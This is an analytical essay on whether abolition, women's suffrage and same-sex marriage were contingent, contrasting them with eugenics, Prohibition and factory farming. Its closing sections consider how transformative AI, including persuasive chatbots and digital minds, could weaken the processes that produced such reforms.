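Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown stresses that the moment might not have come, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. On Brown's account, someone as determined as Clarkson would probably have got nowhere in 1750, and Benjamin Lay, who was at least as determined, convinced few people outside his own sect. MacAskill worries more that the moment could have come and nobody would have used it. They agree that abolition needed both the right circumstances and committed people, which makes it less likely than if either alone had been enough.

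Critics object that MacAskill neglects the enslaved. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, argues that he mentions their resistance only in passing and makes a straw man of Williams's economic argument. It adds that he presents Lay as a model activist but leaves out Lay's rejection of capitalist values. Schliesser notes that MacAskill's book does not mention Louverture, Dessalines or Lincoln.

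In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill explains this choice by arguing that enslaved people have resisted throughout history, so their resistance does not explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain and not in earlier slave societies. This is a fair point about timing, though revolts did affect when governments acted. But it is a poor reason to set resistance aside when asking whether slavery would have lasted, because constant resistance might eventually have ended slavery even without Clarkson.

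### Other routes to the same end

There is a good case that slavery would have ended anyway. It had existed for thousands of years, yet the first national campaign against it arose in Britain at about the time Britain became the first country to industrialise. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were unrelated. Brown rejects the usual economic explanations but concedes that "the jury is still out" on the connection.

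Enlightenment ideas were also weakening the defence of slavery. One old justification was that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives. Montesquieu attacked this argument in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and in the following decades many readers came to see it as a convenient fiction. The historian David Eltis argues that once people believed in equal rights, including a right not to be coerced, they moved towards opposing slavery in order to be consistent.

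More people could read such arguments as literacy spread and printing became cheaper. A commenter on the MetaFilter thread *Christopher Brown on why slavery abolition wasn't inevitable* finds it hard to imagine Anthony Benezet in an earlier age, "but once those things appear, there he is."

Parts of North America acted before Britain had a national campaign. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery, and Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, seven years before the London committee first met. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution.

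Schmon argues in *Abolition* that uprisings and humanitarian campaigns together began the end of slavery in the Western world. The rebels of Saint-Domingue forced the end of slavery there before Britain had banned its slave trade, and afterwards they helped drive out a British army.

Brown replies to most of this. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Machines might have replaced field hands, but slaves also worked as household servants, soldiers and Roman officials, and slaveholders exploited many of them sexually. Europeans had talked about natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans. Christians had the Gospels for more than 1,500 years before any of them formed a movement against slavery. The Nation's *The New World Order* likewise criticises what it calls the "latent virtue argument", that Christianity,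 capitalism and patriotism were always antislavery in essence.

These replies weaken the case for each cause alone, but several weak causes together could still have made abolition likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that five separate causes each had a 30% chance of ending slavery by 1950. If the failure of one did not make the others more likely to fail, the chance that at least one would have succeeded is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But planters strong enough to defeat a campaign in Parliament might also have been able to suppress antislavery writing and get more troops to put down revolts, which would make the combined chance lower.

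*Book Review*, a review of MacAskill's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that abolitionists made slavery end sooner, but raises the possibility that other activists would have taken up the cause if the first ones had failed. That seems reasonable. Brown makes a strong case that slavery could have lasted decades longer. MacAskill's suggestion that it might still be legal and widespread today is much more speculative, because every other route to abolition would have had to fail for two centuries.

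### Why the number of countries proves little

Every country has now abolished slavery in law. If each had decided separately, this would be overwhelming evidence that societies tend to reject slavery. But Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's force or example.

Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French antislavery society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. Denmark banned its slave trade partly because it expected Britain and France to ban theirs. Britain used warships to force Brazil to stop importing slaves. Even the American case is connected. The New York Review of Books reports that many historians think there would have been no Civil War without a strong Anglo-American abolitionist movement.

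A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the average correlation between countries' decisions, which is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they all do the same thing. When we estimate how often countries abolish slavery, *n* countries are then worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, a hundred countries are worth about two. Even if *r* is only 0.1, they are worth about nine. Nobody has measured *r* for abolition, but the history suggests that it was high.

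An independent case would be a country that turned against slavery through its own arguments and politics, without foreign pressure or a foreign example that its reformers wanted to follow. A few cases come close:

- **Haiti** is a real exception to Brown's rule, since its people won their freedom while fighting Britain as well as France. But they had the French Revolution to thank for their opportunity.
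- **Korea's** government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves in 1801, apparently without any British influence. Private owners kept theirs, and the country abolished slavery only in 1894, under Japanese pressure.
- **China's** emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9, but he withdrew the ban three years later.
- **Russia** freed more than 20 million serfs in 1861 without a mass campaign. Its government had concluded that the country was backward after losing a war to Britain, France and their allies.

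These cases suggest that rulers in very different societies could find reasons to restrict forced labour. They are much weaker evidence that societies left to themselves abolish it completely and permanently.

### Suffrage and marriage also spread by imitation

Women's suffrage spread through similar connections. An American temperance organiser helped start the movement in New Zealand, and campaigners from several countries founded an international suffrage alliance in 1904. Colonial powers and conquerors imposed the reform on many other countries. The sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan used data on 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that domestic politics mattered less over time and international influences mattered more. By the middle of the twentieth century, a new state that wrote a constitution normally let women vote because that was what modern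 states did.

The earliest adopters are better evidence, because they had few examples to copy. New Zealand, Finland and Norway had different party systems, and each gave women the vote before 1914. But people in all three countries read the same books, and their campaigners knew one another. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of north-eastern North America had a tradition independent of Europe, in which clan mothers chose chiefs and could remove them. This shows that women's political power had more than one origin, but it is not an example of men who had excluded women deciding to admit them.

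Even so, women's suffrage was probably less contingent than abolition. Chance affected when women won the vote much more than whether they eventually did. New Zealand's suffrage bill could easily have failed in 1893, but the campaigners would have tried again, and women elsewhere were already making the same demand. Once most men could vote, it was also harder to justify excluding women.

Same-sex marriage has spread fastest among countries with close ties. Norway, Sweden and Iceland copied Denmark's registered partnerships within seven years, and Belgium followed the Netherlands on marriage in 2003. In January 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published an opinion that same-sex couples should be able to marry, and courts in Costa Rica and Ecuador relied on it. Opponents imitate one another too. Hungary (2021) and Georgia (2024) passed laws resembling Russia's 2013 ban on "propaganda"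 about homosexuality.

An independent case is hard to find for same-sex marriage. Among the Nuer of South Sudan and the Nandi of Kenya, a woman could marry another woman, but usually so that a family without a male heir could get one. These marriages did not rest on the idea that two people of the same sex should be free to marry for love.

MacAskill thinks much apparent agreement between societies came about in this way. He says monogamy, which most past societies did not require, became a worldwide norm largely because European countries were powerful enough to impose it and successful enough for others to copy. On that view, the spread of a norm is better evidence of who had power than of where societies tend to end up. Imitation can involve judgement, as it did for Swiss men who had watched women vote in neighbouring cantons, but a country that adopts a reform to win a treaty or look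 modern has done much less to test the reform's merits.

### What three connected successes can tell us

The three movements also influenced one another. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested that abolition would look less like luck if related moral movements had arisen independently. But Brown thinks the women's rights movement learned a great deal from abolitionism, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. He does not say that either women's rights or gay rights would have been impossible otherwise. Still, if one success led to the next, the three cases are not independent evidence that such changes would have come anyway.

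Suppose we want to know whether causes like these win nine times in ten or five times in ten. Three independent wins would be 5.8 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. But if the first win largely brought about the other two, the three together are little more evidence than a single win, which is only 1.8 times as likely at the higher rate.

Even that is too generous, because people picked these histories for having ended well. To estimate how often such causes succeed, we would need a list chosen without regard to outcome, such as every moral cause that a committed minority was campaigning for in 1790.

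Until someone does this, the histories support a narrower conclusion. A determined movement that survives for decades can wait for a favourable government, a war or a change in the franchise, and its chances are much better than they looked at the start. But we cannot tell from the histories how often such a movement forms, or how often one that lasts still fails. The Quakers, for example, have opposed war for longer than they opposed slavery, without persuading governments to stop fighting wars.

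## Whether the record shows improvement or only change towards present values

The three histories leave out both good causes that lost and bad causes that won. Some of the bad ones had the support of scientists, clergy, mass movements and the Supreme Court. Even with a complete list of causes, someone would have to sort the good from the bad. Anyone who did that today would have got their values from the same history, so they would be likely to approve of how it went whether or not it was an improvement.

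### Eugenic sterilisation

Eugenics was a movement to improve the population by influencing who had children. Its followers disagreed about a great deal, but Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, list five beliefs that most of them shared:

1. Inherited defects caused poverty, crime and drunkenness.
2. Parents passed these defects on in a simple way.
3. People with the defects were having more children than everyone else.
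4. Charity and welfare helped them to do so.
5. Unless this changed soon, civilisation was in danger.

In the United States, educated reformers led the eugenics movement. The biologist Charles Davenport ran a research centre on Long Island that collected family histories, and university presidents, doctors and many public health campaigners supported the movement too. In 1926 the American Eugenics Society offered prizes for sermons on eugenics, and Protestant ministers and rabbis competed for them. The Catholic Church was the largest organised opponent. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty states eventually had one.

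Virginia passed its sterilization law in 1924, and officials chose Carrie Buck, aged 18, to test it in court. Her foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant, by her account because their nephew had raped her. The state argued that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. Its evidence about the baby was little more than a social worker's impression that she did not look quite normal. Buck's own lawyer had sat on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses for her.

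In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck. Justice Holmes, who had refused to help Alabama's Black voters in 1903, wrote that the power to require vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation, and that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". But Buck had done well at school until her foster parents withdrew her, and her daughter later made the honour roll.

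States sterilised at least 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California. Support faded slowly. By the 1940s geneticists knew that heredity was far more complicated than early eugenicists had thought, and Nazi Germany had sterilised about 400,000 people under a law that resembled American proposals. Yet North Carolina carried out most of its roughly 7,600 sterilisations after 1945. The practice largely ended in the 1960s and 1970s, when patients and poor women sued and legislatures repealed the laws, but the Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

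### Prohibition

Prohibition had far more popular support than eugenics. The temperance union had already built support for it, and the Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, organised Protestant congregations to vote for any candidate of either party who opposed alcohol. In December 1917 the House of Representatives passed a constitutional amendment against making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks by 282 votes to 128, a majority of 69%, which was about the same as for the amendment that abolished slavery. All but two of the 48 states ratified the Prohibition amendment.

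The ban took effect in January 1920. Americans drank much less at first, but smugglers and gangs were soon supplying many of them. During the Depression, governments also wanted the tax revenue from legal alcohol. Pauline Sabin, a Republican who had once supported the ban, founded a women's organisation for repeal that claimed more than a million members. It too argued for protecting the home, but from the crime and disrespect for law that it blamed on Prohibition. The states ratified repeal in December 1933.

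Prohibition shows that a sincere mass movement can win a constitutional amendment that most of the country soon regrets. It was a lesser wrong than forced sterilisation, and its supporters were right that drink ruined many families.

### Factory farming

Factory farming spread because new breeds, drugs and cheap feed let farmers raise animals indoors at lower cost, and nobody campaigned for it. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, it did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. They kill about 200 million chickens a day.

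Concern for animals grew over the same period. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49% of adults said they supported a ban on factory farming, though only about one American in twenty is vegetarian.

These three cases are as hand-picked as the three successes, so they cannot show how often the same processes serve bad causes. They do suggest that a mistake lasts longer when those it harms have little political influence. Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years, and drinkers could vote against it. Sterilisation laws lasted more than sixty years, and most people in institutions like Buck's had no political influence. Farm animals also have none, and factory farming is still growing.

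### The hindsight problem

Anyone who calls some of these causes a mistake is assuming that present values are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill write in the Forethought essay that "it's trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values". They point out that people today are products of whatever processes led to modern Western values, so it is no surprise that they prefer those values to older ones.

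A society's history can seem to lead towards its present values even if those values changed at random. Suppose that each generation moves a society's values one step of fixed length in a random direction. After *n* generations, the typical distance from the starting point is √*n* steps. People looking back would find that values four generations ago were about two steps from their own, and values sixteen generations ago about four steps. Their history would therefore look like a long approach to what they now believe. If the Confederacy had won, its heirs could see the same pattern in their own history, leading to the values they held.

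The fact that past values look worse the further back we go is therefore not evidence of improvement. It isn't evidence against improvement either, because a belief can be a product of history and still be true. For example, people hold the true belief that the Earth is billions of years old because the society they grew up in taught it to them.

The hindsight problem applies more to values than to practices, because practices can move away from what people now approve of, as factory farming has. Moorhouse and MacAskill give other examples of what might count as decline, such as the huge rise in imprisonment. They add that someone who thinks it good to create more happy lives might regret the fall in family size. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. People may overlook such losses because it is often taboo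 to call a modern attitude a step backwards.

People who think these changes were moral discoveries start from the fact that many countries moved in the same direction on many subjects, which a random walk would not explain.

### Does moral truth explain the trend?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that the world has become more liberal because liberalism is correct. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion. As a moral realist, he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them.

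He cites the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, the spread of democracy, the end of colonial empires, and a fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. These changes all fit a single outlook, have gone on for centuries, and have affected nearly every country. Natural selection is much too slow to explain changes such as the decline of racism in the 1960s. Saying that culture changed doesn't explain why it changed in this direction.

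Huemer's own explanation depends on reformers. He thinks people have some ability to recognise moral truths by reason, as they do mathematical ones, but that emotion, self-interest and upbringing distort it. In any generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest, though they rarely get far ahead of their society. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. These reformers tend to win arguments because they reason better, and to be heard because they often become writers, professors or leaders. The next generation of reformers starts where they stopped.

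On this account, the injustice of slavery helps explain its abolition without itself acting as a cause. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to notice the injustice eventually, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust. Huemer also uses this account to answer the hindsight problem. We can trust what our culture taught us about slavery if those beliefs came from a reliable process, just as we trust what it taught us about the age of the Earth.

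Eugenics is a difficult case for him. Its leaders were the sort of people he expects to be right, including professors, scientists and a judge famous for his independence, and they believed they were overcoming sentiment and superstition. He can say that eugenics was a brief exception to a long trend. But then his account gives no way to tell, while such people are winning an argument, whether they are ahead of their time or wrong.

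The usual reply to Huemer is a *debunking* explanation, which accounts for people's beliefs without assuming the beliefs are true. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) gives one with several parts. Countries and movements influenced one another, so they did not come to agree independently. Many countries also became richer, healthier and better educated at about the same time, and lived through the same world wars. And if moral rules help people cooperate, societies facing similar problems should arrive at similar rules.

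Like Kumar and Campbell, Hopster thinks people also revise views that conflict with each other. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, for example, may give up one view or look for a relevant difference between the cases. People can do this without any insight into moral truth. It can also make them less inclusive, since they can restore consistency by caring about fewer beings.

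Hopster then uses abolition to test whether recognising a moral truth triggers reform. Many people condemned slavery long before the movement against it gathered strength, which counts against this explanation. Following the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, he argues that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. The delay in Britain fits his argument, but the growth of cotton slavery in America during the same industrial age fits it less well.

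*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, similarly argues that rising wealth, which changes values in predictable ways, explains the pattern far better than slow learning of moral truth. It also casts doubt on whether moral opinion has converged at all, since opinion may be as varied now as it was thousands of years ago.

Hopster is right that the trend is poor evidence for moral truths that exist independently of human minds, because too many other things could have produced it. But his explanation does not rule out that the changes were improvements. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), rejects the realist argument and still holds that social change tends towards moral improvement. In his view, new knowledge, social movements and larger societies push in that direction, and institutions preserve the gains. He also thinks that people in different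 cultures and periods have always agreed on basic values, which would leave little convergence for moral truth to explain.

### Inclusion and threat

Buchanan and Powell start with changes that almost everyone would call progress, such as the end of most slavery, equal rights for women and better treatment of some animals. They ask what these changes have in common, rather than starting from a theory of what is right. One important type of progress is *inclusion*, in which people extend moral concern or rights to those they used to leave out.

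They also distinguish a change for the better from moral progress in a stronger sense, which requires people to have used their moral capacities. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire, perhaps only to collect more tax. Millions of people gained, but it would be odd to credit the Romans with a moral achievement. The fall in murder that Huemer cites may be similar, if people killed one another less mainly because stronger states punished them for it. The same doubt applies to some of the reforms in the three histories, since Sonthonax needed soldiers in Saint-Domingue and Borden needed votes in Canada.

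Buchanan and Powell explain when people become more inclusive by comparing hostility to outsiders with the defences of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemicals from predators while developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Hostility to outsiders, they suggest, protected early humans from attack and infection but deprived them of trade and allies, so humans evolved to express it mainly when they sensed a threat. If so, inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that spreads only where people are fairly safe from violence, disease and scarcity. It can shrink again if those dangers return, or if enough people come to believe that they have.

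Eugenics fits the second possibility. Americans in the 1920s were among the richest and safest people in history, but eugenicists told them that an enemy was multiplying among them. They compared people with supposed defects to vermin and sewage, and calculated what each family would cost the taxpayer. They presented sterilisation as an emergency measure, like quarantine in a plague, for which ordinary rights could be set aside.

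Huemer anticipated an explanation of this kind and objected that aristocrats, the wealthy and secure people of earlier centuries, were usually the oppressors. Buchanan and Powell could answer that aristocrats had rivals and rebellious peasants to fear. But if an imagined threat is enough, one can find a threat behind almost any episode of cruelty, which makes the theory hard to test. Buchanan and Powell accept that no single observation may refute it, and ask critics to judge it by how much it explains.

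Inclusion is not a neutral standard of progress either. People who believe they owe far more to their family, faith or nation than to strangers may see greater inclusion as a loss, and Buchanan and Powell agree that more inclusion is not always better. But whether or not the changes in the three histories were progress, their account implies that those changes are more likely to be reversed if people come to feel less secure.

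### Tests that do not assume the answer

Philosophers can avoid assuming what they want to prove by looking at how a change came about. Anderson recommends this approach, arguing that a process of learning or discovery gives us some reason to trust its result. Three tests follow from this approach, and eugenics is a useful case for checking them.

**Did the change correct factual errors?** The philosopher Charlie Blunden points out in *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (Blog of the APA) that many moral judgements rest partly on claims that can be checked. For instance, someone who condemns homosexuality as unnatural has to account for how common it is among animals. Slavery's defenders said that slaves were content, and opponents of women's suffrage predicted upheaval, but experience proved both wrong. Opponents of same-sex marriage also predicted harm to marriage and children, though a religious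 objection to it does not depend on that prediction.

Eugenics fails this test, since its picture of heredity was mostly false. Even with a simpler picture, the numbers were poor. Suppose that a defect comes from one recessive gene, so that only people who inherit a faulty copy from both parents have it. Most faulty copies are then in healthy carriers, whom sterilisation does not reach. If *q* is the proportion of copies that are faulty, and nobody with the defect has children, the proportion after *n* generations is

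*q* / (1 + *nq*).

If 1 person in 100 has the defect, *q* is 0.1. Reducing the share of people affected to 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 generations, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take 90. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*.

It did not end the argument, because the same formula gives a fall of 17% in the first generation, and the statistician R. A. Fisher, a committed eugenicist, thought a reduction on that scale well worth having. He could not have learned from better facts that it was wrong for the state to sterilise people to achieve it. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, summarising Buchanan in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, writes that the case for coercive eugenics went wrong because of a misunderstanding of rights as well as bad empirical work.

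One test of whether a moral change was an improvement is whether the people affected got a hearing. Women petitioned for the vote, and same-sex couples sued and explained themselves to voters. Enslaved people had fewer opportunities, but some made themselves heard through testimony and revolt. Carrie Buck, whose forced sterilization the US Supreme Court upheld in 1927, had a trial in which nobody spoke for her. Anyone could have seen that problem at the time without knowing any genetics, so the test would have worked then.

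However, Prohibition also passes the test of a fair hearing. Drinkers and brewers had votes, newspapers and money, and the wives of drunkards had finally found a way to be heard. A fair hearing makes an injury harder to overlook, but people can still misjudge whether a remedy will work.

One test of improvement is whether people who have lived under both arrangements prefer the new one. Unlike Kitcher's endless ideal conversation, this test can be carried out. Americans tried Prohibition and repealed it. Swiss men accepted women's suffrage nationally after living with it in some cantons. Massachusetts kept same-sex marriage after seeing it in practice, but support in the United States has fallen since 2022, so the result there is not yet final.

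People who have lived under both the old and new systems may disagree about which was better, and their answers can depend on who asks them. Freed people did not ask to be slaves again, but many of their former owners would gladly have gone back. New Jersey's men let some women vote for three decades and then took that right away. In 1929 two Californian eugenicists, Ezra Gosney and Paul Popenoe, reported that most of the sterilised patients they had contacted were satisfied or had no objection. People who had recently been under an institution's control may not have felt free to complain to its allies, and many later told journalists and state inquiries how much they had lost.

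| Change | Corrected factual errors | Heard the people affected | Kept by people who had lived under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Largely | In part | Yes by freed people, not by many former owners |
| Women's suffrage | Largely | Yes | Yes, after some early reversals |
| Same-sex marriage | In part | Yes | So far |
| Eugenic sterilisation | No | No | No |
| Prohibition | In part | Yes | No |

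Together, the tests separate the three reforms from eugenics and Prohibition, which the trend towards modern values cannot do. They are not completely neutral. A slaveholder could reply that his slaves' opinions did not matter, and to reject that reply we have to assume that everyone affected counts. But the slaveholder would have made the same assumption if someone had proposed to enslave him, and it is a smaller assumption than that slavery is wrong.

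Blog of the APA describes philosopher Nicholas Smyth's approach, which looks at the conditions in which people form their views. Support for personal freedom and equal treatment varies greatly between countries, and a country's wealth, education and access to information predict it better than religion or region does. Smyth argues that these conditions help people get mathematics and science right, so they probably help with morality too. That may be true on average, but the American eugenicists were wealthy, educated and well informed by the standards of their day, and they still made a serious moral error. A process that gave Carrie Buck a real hearing might have prevented it.

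None of these tests works well for factory farming. Animals cannot testify or vote, even if they have lived both in a cage and outdoors. Researchers can let hens choose, and they will work to reach a nest or a place to dust-bathe. This is evidence about what they want, but somebody has to care enough to collect it and then persuade people to pay more for eggs.

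## Which of these processes would still work after transformative AI

The argument from undirected change assumes that the processes behind abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage will still work after transformative AI. They worked in societies where rulers needed ordinary people, most victims could complain, and people had decades to undo a mistake.

All of these processes might still work after transformative AI. The Industrial Revolution transformed Britain, and employers there needed more workers afterwards than before. The difficulty comes if AI can do nearly all paid work, including soldiering and policing.

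| Process | What it relied on | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and other committed minorities | Room to live by different rules | Close surveillance, or the same advice for everyone |
| Mass campaigns and testimony | Victims who could speak | Beings designed not to complain |
| Economic interests | Reforms that cost the powerful little or helped them | An economy that runs on the work of digital minds |
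| Revolt, strikes and war | Rulers who needed workers and soldiers | Machines that work and fight |
| Electoral bargaining | Parties that needed votes and left office when they lost | Governments that can ignore a defeat |
| Courts | Plaintiffs whom judges would hear, and officials who obeyed | Victims with no legal standing |
| Generational turnover | Deaths, and young adults with different views | Much longer lives |

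### Rulers who need nobody

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue and the American South gained their freedom partly because governments at war needed soldiers. A government with machines to harvest its crops and fight its wars would have no reason to offer freedom in return for military service. The machines would also probably not change sides, as soldiers did in Petrograd in 1917 when they joined the crowds their officers had ordered them to disperse. The tsar gave up his throne within days.

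A government that relies on taxing its citizens' earnings has to keep them working and more or less willing to pay. Oil states are the closest existing comparison to a government that doesn't rely on those taxes. Saudi Arabia has long drawn most of its revenue from oil, does not tax its citizens' wages and holds no national elections. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was already a democracy when it discovered the oil. Two countries are weak evidence, but they suggest that people without economic leverage may find it easier to keep existing rights than to win new ones.

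Electoral bargaining could still work if most people had no jobs, since a party needs a pensioner's vote as much as a miner's. But it works only if governments that lose elections leave office. One reason they do is that soldiers and officials might refuse to serve them if they stayed, and AI could remove that reason by replacing those people. Digital minds could also distort the bargaining. On Teele's theory, a party extends the vote to people whose support it needs and expects to get. A party that could make digital minds to order would know how they would vote and could make as many as it needed, so it would have a reason to give them the vote whether or not they deserved it.

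Economic interests could favour either side, as they did before. If machines without feelings did all the work, nobody would gain much from forced labour, and meat grown without animals might become cheaper than chicken. But in Doepke and Tertilt's model, men share power with their wives because education raises earnings, and it would raise them much less if AI did the skilled work. If the machines were digital minds with their own interests, their owners would have as much reason to resist freeing them as cotton planters had to resist emancipation in 1860.

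### Victims who never complain

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that societies stopped much of their cruelty and discrimination because the victims organised, went on strike and argued their own case. Chickens cannot do this, and digital minds might not, because someone could design them never to complain and to willingly do, or even enjoy, servitude that is still bad.

Anderson's theory of protest treats escapes as evidence that slaves were not content, which works because contented people seldom run away. Suppose a company trains a digital mind to say 99 times in 100 that it is happy, whether or not it is. Its saying so is then no reason to believe it. Complaints from a system trained to plead for its freedom would be just as uninformative. Researchers would need other evidence of how such a mind was faring, perhaps from its internal workings, which its owner might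 not let them examine.

Some questions concern people who may never exist. Many views in population ethics, which asks how many people there should be, hold that creating happy lives is good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who are never created cannot complain about it.

A lawyer can sue for someone who cannot speak, but only if the law recognises the victim. New York's highest court held that habeas corpus did not protect Happy the elephant because she was not human, and the same reasoning would exclude a digital mind.

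### Longer lives and fewer dissenters

Longer lives would slow generational turnover without stopping it, because young people would still reach adulthood. Suppose, with invented figures, that new adults make up 1.5% of all adults each year and are 30 years younger than the average adult. Even if nobody died, they would at first raise the average birth year by 0.45 years annually, compared with 0.7 in the earlier example of Firebaugh's method, which included normal deaths. Opinion on same-sex marriage shifted mostly because people changed their minds, so slower turnover would not have delayed that shift much. It would have mattered more for attitudes to premarital sex, which hardly changed within generations.

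Deaths may matter most where a few people hold power for life. The Philadelphia Quakers became stricter about slavery after some of the rich slave owners at their yearly meeting died. A ruler who did not age, or an AI system that governed by the values of whoever trained it, might never be replaced.

Committed minorities needed the freedom to act on their views before most people shared them. Quakers in Philadelphia could free their slaves without anyone's permission, and Swiss cantons and American states tried reforms before their neighbours did. If AI made everyone rich, small groups could more easily live by their own views, but a government could also use AI to monitor all their meetings.

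A less obvious threat is that AI could give everyone similar advice. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that moral progress comes from ideas spreading among many people with different blind spots, who point out one another's errors. The commenter worries that if people hand much of their thinking to AI, a few models with similar reasoning will dominate the exchange. A model trained to give sensible advice would probably have advised Benjamin Lay against using a sword in his protest.

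### Decades to undo a mistake

France restored slavery in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Americans repealed Prohibition after less than fourteen years. Both mistakes could still be corrected, though too late for many people.

Faster technical change would leave less time for these processes to work. The British abolition campaign took 46 years to get from the London committee's first meeting to the emancipation act. If technology advanced ten times as fast, 46 years would bring as much technical change as 460 years at today's pace. AI might help campaigners work faster, but any change that depends on a new generation growing up would take as long as before.

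Some of that technology could also make decisions permanent. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum post from Forethought, estimates a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building better AI) starts within ten years. It argues that many new ways of making outcomes last would then arrive in quick succession. For example, how people first divide up other star systems could strongly influence what happens there long afterwards.

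### Experiments on persuasion

Much of the change over same-sex marriage came from conversations between people who knew each other. People now talk with AI models too, and researchers have tested how persuasive those models are.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something other than politics.

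Relative to that group, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, then faced it again and still lost.

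The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters when the researchers limited it to writing as briefly and slowly as they did. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation was than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

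In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

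The participants had all volunteered for these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people had not chosen to hear. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

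The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

That is reassuring, but only about covert persuasion on one subject over two months. The chatbot could argue its side only when the policy came up, so some people may have heard few of its arguments. A company could also slant its model for years. Even a shift of one percentage point in the vote would have defeated women's suffrage in California in 1911.

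*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found little sign of AI persuasion in the American elections of November 2026. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. The reply rate is the better evidence, since Republicans might have done even worse without the advertising.

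But people do choose to consult chatbots, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive when it is right. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief.

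AI persuasion would therefore favour well-supported causes only if the companies or governments controlling the models made it do so. They could also require chatbots to carry a warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. Such warnings would protect people from bad causes, but would also make good ones harder to promote.

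### Evidence and advocates for those who lack them

AI could also make some past failures less likely to recur. A free, competent AI lawyer could have found Carrie Buck's school reports and used them to challenge the claim that she was feeble-minded. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

AI could gather evidence about beings that cannot speak. Researchers have learned what hens want from experiments with small numbers of them. With cameras and AI, researchers could follow the behaviour of every hen in a barn, which would give campaigners a much stronger case.

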